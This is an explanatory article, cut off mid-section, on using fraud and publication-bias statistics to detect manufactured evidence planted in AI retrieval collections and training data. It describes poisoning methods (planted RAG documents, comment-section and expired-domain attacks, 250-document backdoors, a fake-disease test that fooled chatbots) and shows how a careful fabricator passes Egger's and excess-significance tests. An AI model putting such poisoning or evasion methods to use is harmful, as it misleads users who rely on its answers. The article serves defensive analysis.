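# Using tests for research fraud and publication bias to detect manufactured evidence in AI retrieval and training data

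## How poisoned evidence and research forensics work

Research forensics is the practice of checking whether published findings could have come about in the way their authors report. An investigator may, for example, test whether a reported average is arithmetically possible or look for odd sentences that recur across dozens of supposedly unrelated papers. Heathers (2025) teaches how to use such tools in *An Introduction to Forensic Metascience*. Motulsky explains in *Book Review* that the aim is to find out whether results are internally consistent, which is a broader question than whether somebody cheated.

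People built these tools to protect human readers of journals, but many questions now go to AI systems instead. An AI system draws its answers from an *evidence pool*, the documents and datasets it retrieves when asked or learned from in training. An adversary can add *manufactured evidence* to the pool, meaning documents or data made to look like independent findings that support a chosen conclusion. *Poisoning* means planting material so that an AI system gives the answer the planter wants. Whether research forensics can catch it depends partly on how the material enters the pool.

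### How planted material reaches a language model

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. *Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) also gives it documents to draw on. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a RAG system: a collection of documents, a retriever that searches the collection, and the model. An embedding model converts each document into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the system converts it in the same way, and the retriever picks the few documents whose lists are closest to the question's. The system puts those documents and the question into one prompt, and the model uses that prompt to write its answer.

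In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe building the collection as the first stage of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The operator gathers raw content from outside sources, and software splits it into chunks and indexes them. An outsider can interfere at this stage without touching the model, because anyone can publish a web page and a collection that includes web pages may take it in. *TRIS* (2026), a proposed defense for such systems, notes that an attacker needs access only to the collection, and that RAG does not check the evidence it retrieves by default.

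A planted document has to rank high for the target question and then push the model towards the attacker's answer. Researchers measure how often this works by the *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which the system gives that answer. *TRIS* summarises an early demonstration in which five planted documents per question were enough for a rate above 90%. Some planted documents contain a command addressed to the model, which a filter can look for. Manufactured evidence can instead read like any other finding, with no command in it, which is why tests built for scientific papers are of interest here. Researchers have also put little work into cleaning the collection itself. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of 64 attack papers cover attacks on the collection before retrieval, while only 4 of 56 defence papers cover defences at that stage.

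To train a model, a developer runs a very large body of text, mostly from the web, through it and adjusts its parameters until it predicts that text well. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists Wikipedia, social media and news platforms as places where an adversary can leave material for web crawlers to collect.

Most of what an outsider writes online never reaches a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much does, using simulated comments under web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. Of the comments they substituted, 71.9% survived the program that extracts plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the stages gives

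0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13% of pages. All of Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training set they used for comparison. The 0.13% is closer to a ceiling than a forecast, though, because it supposes an adversary who tries every page and can post wherever comments appear.

Other attacks exploit how curators assemble datasets. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that some image datasets are lists of web addresses, and that an address can change hands after the curator has looked at it. An adversary could have controlled 0.01% of either of two very large datasets for $60. Wikipedia's periodic snapshots are also vulnerable because they preserve vandalism even if editors remove it minutes later. Six of the ten datasets in the study have since adopted integrity checks, which confirm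 that a downloaded file matches the one the curator saw.

An adversary may need only a small number of poisoned documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents implanted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed hardly changed with model size, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. Changing a model's answer on a disputed question is a different task, and 250 documents may not be enough for it. Graf and colleagues used planted text to shift models' preferences between rival companies, but later instruction tuning removed most of the effect in their larger models.

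The operator of a retrieval collection can inspect a suspicious document and delete it. But Graf and colleagues warn that once a model has learned from the document, fixing the model may require retraining it from scratch.

In early 2024, a team in Sweden tested the whole chain in public by posting two blog entries and two preprints about bixonimania, a nonexistent eye condition, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*. The lead author's surname translates roughly as "loser", and the papers cited *Star Trek* and *The Simpsons*. Futurism reports that Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the search engine Perplexity nonetheless presented the disease as real, and that ChatGPT gave different answers a few days apart. Four documents were enough, perhaps because there was no genuine writing about bixonimania to compete with them.

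### Four kinds of distorted evidence

Most distorted evidence in a pool comes from sources other than poisoning. If a forensic test cannot tell these sources apart, its users will accuse the wrong people, or will remove honest work and leave the planted material in place.

*Publication bias* is the distortion that arises when authors and journals publish positive or significant results more readily than others. Authors gain publications from this, and journals gain striking papers. The evidence can be skewed even if every available study is sound, because other studies are missing. The bias shows up as an excess of success, meaning more significant results than studies of that size should produce. Tests for this excess can be disputed. The blog Replication Index recounts that Ongchoco, Walter-Terrill and Scholl, whose article had been tested this way, replied that the method raises false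 alarms when critics apply it opportunistically or to studies of different hypotheses.

Crone (2025), in *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, observes that p-values often don't match the test statistics printed beside them, and attributes this mostly to careless write-ups. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Careless errors aren't made for gain, so they should be scattered through a literature without all favouring one conclusion.

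A reference to a paper that doesn't exist used to be good evidence of fabrication, but it can now come from an honest author in a hurry. *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), a Chinese news interview about AI and biomedical research, features Maxim Topaz, who led a large audit of references in medical papers. Topaz explained that careless authors used to get a page number wrong or misstate a finding, but the paper they cited existed. References invented by AI point to papers that do not exist, with real researchers' names and plausible dates attached. Topaz began the audit after a chatbot inserted an invented reference into a commentary that Topaz was polishing. Topaz had checked the commentary several times, but it was a journal editor who caught the reference.

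Researchers who want publications to advance their careers can buy them from a *paper mill*, a business that produces and sells fabricated or low-quality research papers in bulk. *Fake publications in biomedical science* puts the fee at $1,000 to $25,000 a paper, and according to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, the first and last places on the author list are the most expensive. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* cites an estimate of more than 400,000 suspected mill papers over twenty years. Mills need to produce papers quickly, which accounts for many of the traces they leave, such as stock sentences with the technical terms swapped, reused figures, incorrect reagents, and citations to the mill's other papers. A lone fraudster may leave none of these. The psychologist Diederik Stapel, whose case Crone describes, invented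 data for 55 co-authored studies and ten doctoral theses, and the signs of his fraud were in the numbers.

A paper mill's customers usually don't care what their papers conclude, so mill papers need not agree with one another, but they can still corrupt answers. *Is AI poisoning the scientific literature?* notes that reviewers already unknowingly cite retracted papers in systematic reviews, and that most of these reviews remain uncorrected a year after someone notifies their authors.

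Evidence planted to steer an answer starts from a conclusion that benefits someone, such as a manufacturer facing regulation. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) uses the tobacco company Brown & Williamson as its historical model, which wrote in a 1969 internal memo that "doubt is our product". In the corporate cases the paper reviews, a company designed or funded the research, hired writers to draft it, and recruited academics to sign it and place it in good journals, while hiding its own role. Gyevnár and colleagues argue that AI has made this cheaper. In their own experiment, a manipulated dataset in an online repository led AI research agents to the planted conclusion in about half of the runs.

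The individual documents in such a campaign may be excellent. A ghostwritten paper can report real measurements, average them correctly, and pass every arithmetic check. Better evidence comes from the relationships between documents, such as a hidden common origin or overly close agreement between supposedly independent sources. *Provenance*, the record of where a document or dataset came from and who handled it, matters more here than in the other cases. Agreement alone is weak evidence of a campaign, because publication bias also produces a one-sided literature, as does a conclusion that is true.

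### The logic of a forensic test

In the 1930s the statistician R. A. Fisher went back over Gregor Mendel's counts of pea plants. Mendel's theory predicts fixed ratios, such as three yellow peas to one green, and chance should make real counts miss the ratio by a little each time. Mendel's counts missed by too little, again and again. Error Statistics' *Who ya gonna call for statistical Fraudbusting?* (2014) quotes the statistician Richard Gill on how the method works. A conventional test of fit gives the probability of a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one. Fisher reversed it and calculated the probability of a discrepancy at least as small. He then combined the probabilities p₁ to pₖ from k independent experiments into one figure,

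X = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ),

which follows a known curve, the chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, if chance alone is at work. The combination is what gives the method its force. A fit so close that one honest experiment in five would match it is unremarkable. Thirty such fits in a row have a combined probability of roughly 1 in 500.

Other forensic tests share this reasoning. A genuine process produces regularities, and someone who invents the result will probably break them unless they know about them and take care. Random sampling produces scatter, and people who make up numbers tend to include too little of it. Real questionnaire data contain correlations, such as between depression and anxiety, which a fabricator may forget to reproduce. Mass production can also add patterns that genuine work lacks, such as a paper mill's stock sentences. In every case, the investigator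 compares the item with what the genuine process would have produced and flags it if the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

A flag therefore means only that the item fits the assumed process badly, and the assumption itself may be wrong. Not every fabricator is careless, either. When Crone compared retracted psychology papers with legitimate ones, three of the four tests did no better than chance at telling them apart.

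From this reasoning it follows that a test can move from journals to an AI system's evidence pool on three conditions.

A forensic test works only if genuine data in the new pool show the regularity it checks for. Under Benford's law, which is popular with financial auditors, the leading digit a appears in many kinds of data with probability log₁₀((a + 1)/a), so about 30% of figures begin with 1 and under 5% with 9. Crone points out that psychological data seldom meet the law's requirements, which include a wide range of values and little rounding. Applied to answers on a seven-point scale, the test would flag honest researchers. Similarly, near-identical reports of a study on the web may indicate a planted campaign, but news sites also reprint the same press release every day. *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* warns against running such tests automatically over large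 numbers of studies, because violated assumptions can increase both false positives and false negatives, and recommends comparison with genuine data on the same topic.

The test must also have the inputs it needs. Some checks require the original measurements, which psychologists rarely share. Others need only a mean and the number of participants, but retrieval software splits documents into chunks, so these two numbers may end up in different chunks. In training data, extraction has already removed page layout and navigation, which may have helped show who wrote what.

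Faking the regularity must also take money or labour, or make the fabricated material less effective. Otherwise, an *adaptive adversary*, meaning a fabricator who knows the test and changes the material to pass it, will simply fake the regularity too. For example, Jin and colleagues look for clusters of unusually similar documents. Adversaries can escape the search by planting fewer or more varied documents, but they then succeed less often. Statistical realism, however, has become easy to fake. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* warns that AI trained on open data can generate results that meet the expected statistical standards without an experiment. Xu and colleagues see the same trend in planted text, where fluent documents that blend into the collection get past defences that search for anomalies.

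This third condition is the hardest to establish from the forensic literature, because most known cases involve people who did not expect anyone to run the test.

### Error rates and the effect of rarity

Four quantities describe how well a test does. *Sensitivity* is the share of fabricated items that the test flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags, and specificity is one minus this rate. The *base rate* is the share of all items in the pool that are fabricated. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged items that are in fact fabricated, and it follows from the other three. With sensitivity S, false positive rate F and base rate B,

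PPV = (S × B) / (S × B + F × (1 − B)).

The numerator is the rate of correct flags, and the denominator is the rate of all flags. Many studies also report the *AUROC*, the chance that a test scores a random fabricated item as more suspicious than a random genuine one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so a test with a high AUROC can still be wrong nearly every time it raises a flag when fabricated items are rare.

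One of Jin and colleagues' trials used a collection of 2.68 million genuine documents and 500 added by an adversary. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, which would be hard to achieve with most forensic tests.

| | Planted | Genuine |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 450 | 26,800 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 2,653,200 |
| Total | 500 | 2,680,000 |

Of the 27,250 flags, 450 are correct, so the positive predictive value is 1.65%. Someone checking the flags by hand would go through about sixty documents for each planted one. For half the flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.017%.

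Computer security researchers have long known about this problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson showed that when break-ins are rare, the false alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness, however many break-ins it catches. Similarly, Topaz told 林 that because the reference audit covered more than 125 million references, even a tiny error rate produced a huge number of false alarms, and the team had to add further stages, including human review.

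The base rate for scientific papers is uncertain. Crone cites a study that found 0.82 of every 10,000 psychology articles had been retracted for misconduct, and a meta-analysis that put the share with fabricated data at 1.9%. With the test above, the lower figure gives a PPV of 0.7% and the higher one about 64%, so the test could be nearly useless or quite helpful, depending on which estimate is closer to the truth.

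False positives are a bigger problem in training sets. If the documents used to train the largest model in the 250-document experiments averaged 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), there were about 260 million of them, and roughly one in a million was planted. Our hypothetical test would find 225 of the 250 planted documents and wrongly flag 2.6 million others.

A flag is more likely to be right if the test runs after retrieval, on the fetched documents. Suppose the system fetches ten documents for a targeted question and five are planted. The base rate is then 50%, and about 99% of flags would be right. If no adversary has targeted the question, every flag is false, and the operator does not know in advance which questions have been targeted.

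The harm from a false flag depends on how the flag is used. Jin and colleagues found that wrongly deleting genuine documents did little harm in their collections, because other documents held the same information. That is somewhat reassuring for popular subjects, but on an obscure one the deleted document may be the only genuine source. A PPV of 1.65% is also far too low to justify publicly accusing a named scientist.

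## Tests for publication bias

Statisticians have been building tests for missing studies since the 1980s. The tests work on a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies of one question. They may also react to studies that an adversary plants in an evidence pool, because adding studies can make the results lopsided, just as removing them can.

### Effect sizes and the funnel plot

An *effect size* puts a study's result on a scale that other studies share. In a trial with a treated and an untreated group, it is often the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. An effect of 0.40 means that the average treated person scores 0.4 standard deviations above the average untreated one. The *standard error* measures how far chance typically moves the estimate from the true value. For a small effect and N participants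 split into two equal groups, it is about 2/√N, which is 0.20 for 100 people and 0.05 for 1,600. Researchers usually call a result significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

The simplest meta-analysis assumes that every study estimates the same true effect. Its result, the *fixed-effect average*, weights each study by the inverse of its squared standard error (SE):

average = Σ (effect / SE²) / Σ (1 / SE²).

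The study of 1,600 people therefore counts sixteen times as much as the study of 100.

A *funnel plot* shows each study as a point, with its effect size on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, and with the most precise studies at the top. Chance scatters the effect sizes of small studies widely and those of large studies very little, so a complete set of studies forms a symmetrical funnel. Renkewitz and Keiner (2019) explain in *How to detect publication bias in psychological research* that if nonsignificant results stay unpublished, small studies with small effects go missing, which empties a bottom corner of the funnel and makes effect sizes rise with standard errors.

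People looking at the same funnel plot often disagree about whether it is lopsided. Egger, Davey Smith and colleagues (1997), in *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test*, therefore replaced the judgement by eye with a regression. They divided each effect by its standard error and fitted a straight line against precision, which is one over the standard error:

effect / SE = a + b × (1 / SE).

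Multiplying through by the standard error makes the two constants easier to interpret:

effect = b + a × SE.

Here b is the effect the line predicts for a very large study, and the intercept a is the rate at which effects grow as studies get less precise. In a symmetrical funnel, a is close to zero, and it moves further from zero the more the results of small studies differ from those of large ones.

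To test whether the intercept has predictive value, Egger and colleagues found eight medical questions on which a large trial had followed a meta-analysis of smaller ones. In four of them the meta-analysis and the large trial disagreed, and each time the meta-analysis was more favourable. The regression showed asymmetry in three of those four cases and in none of the four where the results agreed. The remaining case of disagreement included only six trials, and it also showed asymmetry after nine more were added. These results are encouraging, but eight cases are very few. Because most meta-analyses contain few trials, the team also set a lenient threshold of p < 0.1, which by design has a false-positive rate of one in ten.

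Egger's test assumes that studies go missing from only one side of the funnel plot, and that small studies are more likely to go missing than large ones. Schneck (2017) points out in *Examining publication bias* that if journals favor striking results in either direction, both bottom corners of the funnel can empty while the plot stays symmetrical. The test also needs studies of different sizes, because it can't fit a line if all the standard errors are the same.

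### Tests based on significant results

The *test for excess significance* needs no variation in study size. It starts from statistical power, the probability that a study of a given size finds a significant result if the effect has a given true value. The analyst takes the meta-analytic average as the true effect, works out each study's power, and adds the powers up to get E, the number of significant results to expect among M studies. If O is the number that the studies report, then

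χ² = (O − E)² / E + (O − E)² / (M − E)

measures the discrepancy. Ten studies with 50% power should produce about five significant results, so nine would be suspicious. Daryl Bem's 2011 article on extrasensory perception reported nine out of ten. Replication Index's *The Replicability Index Is the Most Powerful Tool to Detect Publication Bias* (2020) gives p = 0.018 for it on this test, and adds that Bem's original data confirm the suspicion: in one case Bem had merged four nonsignificant samples into a single significant one.

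The test for excess significance assumes that nonsignificant results go missing regardless of study size and that all the studies share one true effect. It also tends to understate publication bias, because the bias inflates the average effect and therefore the calculated power, which raises the expected number of significant results.

A *p-curve* shows how only the significant p-values are distributed between 0 and 0.05. They spread evenly if there is no real effect, and most are very small if there is one. A cluster just below 0.05 suggests that researchers reanalysed their data until the result became significant, a practice known as p-hacking. The method treats the published significant results as a fair sample of all significant results, so it cannot show how many nonsignificant ones are missing. The same shape can also have different causes. *The Replication Crisis and Open Science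 in Psychology*, a journal editorial, summarises a simulation in which p-values clustered towards 0.05 although every study reflected a true effect and nobody had p-hacked.

*Selection models* describe the missing studies explicitly. The simplest version estimates the mean true effect, how much true effects vary between studies, and a weight w, which is the chance that a nonsignificant result gets published relative to a significant one. If w is 0.5, half of the nonsignificant results are missing. The model assumes that true effects follow a bell curve and that every nonsignificant result is equally likely to go unpublished, whether its p-value is 0.06 or 0.60.

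*Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (Schimmack, 2026) tests the model on simulated data that violate both assumptions. Half of the nonsignificant results were missing, but weak studies were more likely to be missing than strong ones, and the true effects did not follow a bell curve. The model estimated w at 1.20, which would mean that nonsignificant results were more likely to appear than significant ones. The true average effect was zero, but the uncorrected estimate was 0.13, and the model's correction raised it to 0.17.

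*Z-curve*, which Schimmack developed with František Bartoš, makes no assumption about how the true effects are distributed. It uses the z-values of the significant results (each effect divided by its standard error). Many values just above 1.96 indicate weak studies, which should also have produced many nonsignificant results. Z-curve uses the mix of weak and strong studies to estimate the expected discovery rate (EDR), the share of all studies conducted that came out significant. The analyst compares this with the observed discovery rate (ODR), the share of published studies that came out significant.

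Suppose that researchers run 100 studies with 50% power and journals publish all 50 significant results but only 25 of the 50 nonsignificant ones. The EDR is 50%, while the ODR is 50/75, or 67%. Schimmack converts the two rates into the weight that selection models use:

w = EDR × (1 − ODR) / (ODR × (1 − EDR)).

In this case w is 0.5, which is correct. Z-curve assumes that publication depends on significance alone. P-hacking adds results just above 1.96, which makes the estimate of missing studies too high. If journals also favour larger effects among the significant results, the estimate is too low.

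### How often the tests are wrong

Nobody knows exactly which studies are missing from a real literature, so statisticians test these methods on simulated ones. Renkewitz and Keiner simulated meta-analyses with different effect sizes, numbers of studies and kinds of bias, and applied six tests to each. No test was consistently the best, and all six performed badly when true effects varied between studies or when a nonsignificant result had even a small chance of publication. Real literatures in psychology usually have both features, so Renkewitz and Keiner expect much of the bias there to go unnoticed whichever test analysts use.

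In *Just how common is positive publication bias* (2019), Retraction Watch interviewed a researcher who had found much the same. In simulations that imitated real meta-analyses of similar studies, the tests had reasonable power only if every nonsignificant result was missing.

Schneck's simulations used 100 or 1,000 studies per meta-analysis, well above the median of 28 found in one survey that Schneck cites. In a typical biased condition with 100 studies and one true effect, Egger's test detected the bias 57% of the time and the test for excess significance 52%. Neither exceeded the intended false alarm rate of 5%, and the test for excess significance stayed near 1%. However, the test for excess significance lost 6.4 percentage points of power for every ten-point rise in I², the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences between studies and not chance. At an I²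 of 70%, it would detect the bias less than 10% of the time. Egger's test kept its power as effects varied, but lost 11 percentage points if researchers p-hacked instead of hiding whole studies.

Schimmack went further in July 2026, concluding from earlier simulations that detecting bias with fewer than 100 studies is "practically impossible". In one of those simulations, from 1996, a selection model given 100 studies with extreme bias detected it less than a quarter of the time. In new simulations, Schimmack tried six tests on 100, 300 and 1,000 studies after removing about 70% of the nonsignificant results. Selection models and z-curve did best. The table shows how often each detected the bias. "Step" means that all nonsignificant results were equally likely to be removed, as selection models assume, and "graded" means that the chance of removal depended on a study's power.

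| False positives among significant results | Studies | Selection model, step | Z-curve, step | Selection model, graded | Z-curve, graded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | 77% | 43% | 37% | 46% |
| None | 1,000 | 95% | 83% | 67% | 74% |
| 40% | 100 | 36% | 11% | 7% | 5% |
| 40% | 1,000 | 43% | 31% | 10% | 27% |

The two methods had false alarm rates between 0 and 10%, so a flag from either was some evidence of bias, but the lack of a flag was very little evidence that a literature was sound. With graded selection, shown in the third row, the methods were barely more likely to flag a biased literature than a sound one.

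"Practically impossible" is too strong as a general rule. Bem's ten studies were enough to detect bias because almost all were significant despite low power. In Replication Index's earlier simulations, the R-Index, a test that corrects for the inflation of power, did well with 20 studies. The 2026 simulations are harder because they mix real effects with false positives and include some null results. With a modest number of studies, tests can detect bias in a literature on one narrow question if every null result was suppressed, but they mostly can't in a broad literature that contains some null results.

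Schimmack runs Replication Index, devised the R-Index and helped to develop z-curve, so readers have reason to be somewhat cautious about which method appears best. Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2026), in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, warn that statisticians who propose a method tend to test it on simulated data that suit it. They propose shared benchmarks as a remedy and built one for methods that try to correct an average for publication bias. Almost all of these methods found a significant effect nearly as often when there was none as when there was one. The only exception was RoBMA, which Bartoš helped to create. An AI system that applied a standard correction to a biased literature could therefore still report an effect that doesn't exist.

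Schimmack prefers estimating how much bias the data allow to testing whether there is any. In the simulations, z-curve's 95% confidence intervals contained the true amount of bias 97% of the time, while the selection model's did so only about half the time. However, z-curve's intervals can be very wide. For 862 published results on social priming (the claim that subtle cues change people's behaviour), its interval for the share of nonsignificant results that were missing ran from 0% to 86%.

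### Why honest literatures raise alarms

Small studies can find larger effects even without publication bias. Doctors may first try a treatment on a few very ill patients, who have the most to gain. A small trial may deliver the treatment more intensively than a large one can. Large trials usually come later, when the standard care given to the control group may have improved. In each case the funnel plot is lopsided even though every study was published. Schneck adds that researchers who expect a large effect may deliberately plan a small study, since they need fewer participants to detect it. Egger's test had a low false alarm rate in Schneck's simulations, but that result depends on the simulations leaving out these other causes of lopsided plots.

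Egger and colleagues listed such causes themselves, alongside publication bias, poor study design, chance and fraud. Stuck, Rubenstein and Wieland (1998) replied in the same journal that they had nonetheless overinterpreted one of their plots, arguing that its asymmetry was probably due to true heterogeneity, meaning real differences in effect between studies.

Heterogeneity can also make the test for excess significance indicate bias where there is none. Suppose that 100 studies all have a standard error of 0.20, and that the true effect is 0.40 in half of them and zero in the other half. Each study has 17% power to detect the average effect of 0.20, so the test is based on an expected 17 significant results. But the studies of the real effect have about 52% power, and the others produce false positives 5% of the time, which makes about 28 significant results. This excess is statistically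 significant (p = 0.003), although no study is missing.

The false alarms also occurred in Renkewitz and Keiner's simulations, where the test for excess significance had a false alarm rate above 10% in some conditions, although the nominal rate was 5%. Schneck's simulations did not show this problem, perhaps because their effects were stronger. When average power is well above 50%, variation between studies lowers the number of significant results instead of raising it.

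### Five planted studies

A small example shows how these tests respond to added studies. Ten genuine studies of a treatment all find an effect of zero. Two studies have each of the standard errors 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, which correspond to sample sizes from 1,600 participants down to 64. A crude fabricator adds five studies of 100 people each, all with an effect of 0.40 and a standard error of 0.20. A careful fabricator adds five studies with the same effect of 0.40 but with the same spread of standard errors as the genuine ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, the results have no chance scatter.

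The weights of the ten genuine studies add up to 1,170.9. Each crude fabrication has a weight of 1/0.20² = 25, so the five together have 125, and the fixed-effect average is

(0.40 × 125) / (1,170.9 + 125) = 0.039.

The careful fabrications have a combined weight of 585.4, exactly half that of the genuine studies, and the average is

(0.40 × 585.4) / (1,170.9 + 585.4) = 0.133.

For Egger's test, each genuine study has an effect divided by standard error of 0. Each crude fabrication has 0.40/0.20 = 2, at a precision of 1/0.20 = 5, which is towards the low end. The fitted line is

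effect / SE = 1.21 − 0.07 × (1 / SE),

and the intercept of 1.21 differs from zero with p = 0.016. The careful fabrications lie on the line effect / SE = 0.40 × (1 / SE), which passes through the origin, as does the flat line of the genuine studies. Since both groups have the same mix of precisions, the regression averages the two lines and gets

effect / SE = 0 + 0.133 × (1 / SE).

The intercept is exactly zero.

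| | Crude set | Careful set |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed-effect average | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Egger's intercept | 1.21 | 0 |
| Significant results, reported | 5 | 4 |
| Significant results, expected | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Disagreement between studies (Q) | 18 | 62 |

The careful set moves the average more than three times as far as the crude set and passes Egger's test perfectly. It also passes the test for excess significance, because the planted studies have raised the average effect and therefore the expected number of significant results. A p-curve would even support the careful set, because three of its four significant p-values are below 0.01, which is the pattern of a real effect. The crude set's five significant p-values are all 0.046, just under the threshold.

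The remaining sign is disagreement among the studies, which Q measures by adding up their squared distances from the average, each divided by the study's squared standard error. For 15 studies of one true effect, chance alone makes Q about 14. Chance scatter, which the example leaves out, would raise the two values in the table to about 32 and 76, so both sets disagree more than chance would explain, and the careful one far more. But a high Q is common in honest literatures, for the reasons given above. It can prompt someone to ask why a third of the studies found something that the others didn't, but it doesn't indicate which group to distrust.

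Realistic chance scatter in all fifteen results would also make Egger's test miss the crude set nearly half the time, even at the lenient significance threshold of 0.1.

To remove the asymmetry, the careful fabricator must claim about 2,300 participants across the five studies instead of 500, including 1,600 in a single study. A trial registry or a hospital may be able to confirm that no such study took place. The fabricator could also remove most of the disagreement between studies by planting an effect of 0.10 instead of 0.40. Q would then hardly rise above its normal level, but the average would move only to 0.03.

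### From meta-analyses to evidence pools

All of these tests require effect sizes and standard errors from separate studies of one question. Most documents that a retriever fetches, such as news stories, blog posts and product pages, contain neither. Several documents may also describe the same study, which the tests would then count more than once. Even if every document were a separate trial, a RAG system usually puts only a few into the prompt. The tests perform poorly even with 100 studies, so they would reveal little with ten. The operator could instead use software to extract results from the whole collection and group them by question, then run the tests on each group. This is feasible for a database of clinical trials but hardly feasible for the open web.

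Retrieval adds another problem because it also selects studies. A meta-analyst tries to find every study on a question, and the tests are based on the assumption that any missing studies were never published. A retriever returns only the closest matches to a query. Chauhan (2026) argues in *Dead Science Walking* that a query phrased as a hypothesis often resembles the abstracts that support it more than those of studies that found nothing, which may use different language. Authors also tend to leave negative findings out of titles, abstracts and keywords, where search systems look. A positive test result on retrieved documents may therefore be due to the ranking, even if the collection is complete and no adversary has tampered with it.

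The underlying literature is short of null results anyway. Chauhan's concern is with AI systems that automate research, which learn from published papers and retrieve them. The paper defines a *null result gap* as the share of a literature's hypotheses that it presents as successful minus the share that really hold up:

gap = P(presented as successful) − P(true or replicates).

For psychology, Chauhan takes 92% as the share presented as successful. About 36% replicated in a large project that repeated 100 published studies, which gives a gap of 0.56. The estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. Chauhan describes these estimates as rough. They come from replication projects, not from counting papers in any AI system's training data or retrieval collection. They also cover more than missing studies, because a published finding can fail to replicate for other reasons,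 such as p-hacking or a weak original study.

Chauhan then suggests that an AI research system could amplify the distortion 2.18 times, by multiplying assumed factors of 1.4 for retrieval, 1.3 for text generation and 1.2 for automated evaluation. These assumptions are based loosely on related studies, and nobody has measured the factors in a working system. The case for a large gap in the literature is much stronger than the case for this multiplier.

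This shortage produces false positives when someone tests for planted evidence. Egger and colleagues found asymmetry in 38% of 37 meta-analyses from leading medical journals and in 13% of 38 from the Cochrane Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of medical treatments. Chance alone would produce 10% at their threshold, barely below the Cochrane figure. If none of these literatures contained manufactured evidence, both percentages would be false positive rates for Egger's test as a poisoning detector. The test for excess significance may do worse on short series of experiments. According to Replication Index, an audit of 44 articles from the journal *Psychological Science* found signs of bias in 82%. Because poisoning is probably rare, nearly every flagged result at such rates would reflect ordinary publication bias.

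A company that wants to cast doubt on a hazard, as Brown & Williamson did with tobacco, benefits from studies that find no effect. If a literature lacks null results, planted ones fill the gap that these tests look for, so the poisoned evidence pool would appear less biased than the original.

The tests are likely to be most useful to an AI system that compiles systematic reviews of clinical trials, where effect sizes are available and trial registries list the studies that should exist. Asymmetry or strong disagreement could help a reviewer decide which questions to examine first. The simulations above cannot show how often the tests would catch an adversary, because they hide or distort genuine results but never add fabricated studies. It is unclear whether anyone has run these tests on a deliberately poisoned pool of studies.

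## Checks on reported means, p-values and result tables

Tests for publication bias need many studies of the same question, but other checks work on a single paper. These checks compare numbers that the paper reports, such as a mean and the number of participants, to find combinations that no set of data could produce. They don't require the original data, so anyone with the published text can run them.

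### Impossible means

Suppose 20 people rate their happiness in whole numbers from 1 to 7. The ratings add up to a whole number, and the mean is this total divided by 20. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45, and a total of 70 gives 3.50. No total gives 3.47, so a paper that reports this mean contains an error.

Nick Brown and James Heathers turned this observation into a test called GRIM, for granularity-related inconsistency of means. Anaya (2016), in *The GRIMMER test*, sets out its steps:

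1. Multiply the reported mean by the number of people.
2. Round the result to the nearest whole number.
3. Divide by the number of people again.
4. Round to as many decimals as the paper reports, and compare with the reported mean.

For the happiness ratings, 3.47 × 20 is 69.4, which rounds to 69. Since 69/20 is 3.45, not 3.47, the mean fails the check.

GRIM gets weaker as samples grow, because the possible means move closer together. With 20 people, only 20 of the 100 two-decimal values from 3.00 to 3.99 are possible, so a fabricator who makes up a mean has a one-in-five chance of hitting one. With 80 people the chance is four in five. With 100 or more, every two-decimal value is possible and nothing can fail. Anaya gives the condition for the test to work as

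G / N > 10⁻ᴰ,

where G is the smallest step between possible answers, N is the number of people and D is the number of decimals in the reported mean. A paper that reports three decimals instead of two is therefore open to the test with up to 999 people. Averaging several questions has the opposite effect. If each person's happiness score is the average of five ratings, it moves in steps of 0.2, and with two decimals the test works only for fewer than 20 people.

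Papers usually report more than one mean, which gives the investigator more values to check. The table shows how likely invented means are to pass if the fabricator picks their decimals at random.

| People | One invented mean passes | Five invented means all pass |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10% | 0.001% |
| 20 | 20% | 0.03% |
| 50 | 50% | 3% |
| 80 | 80% | 33% |
| 95 | 95% | 77% |
| 100 or more | 100% | 100% |

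In *The GRIM Test* (2017), Brown and Heathers examined 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals and could apply the test to only 71. Of those, 36 contained at least one impossible mean and 16 contained several.

### Standard deviations and reconstructed data

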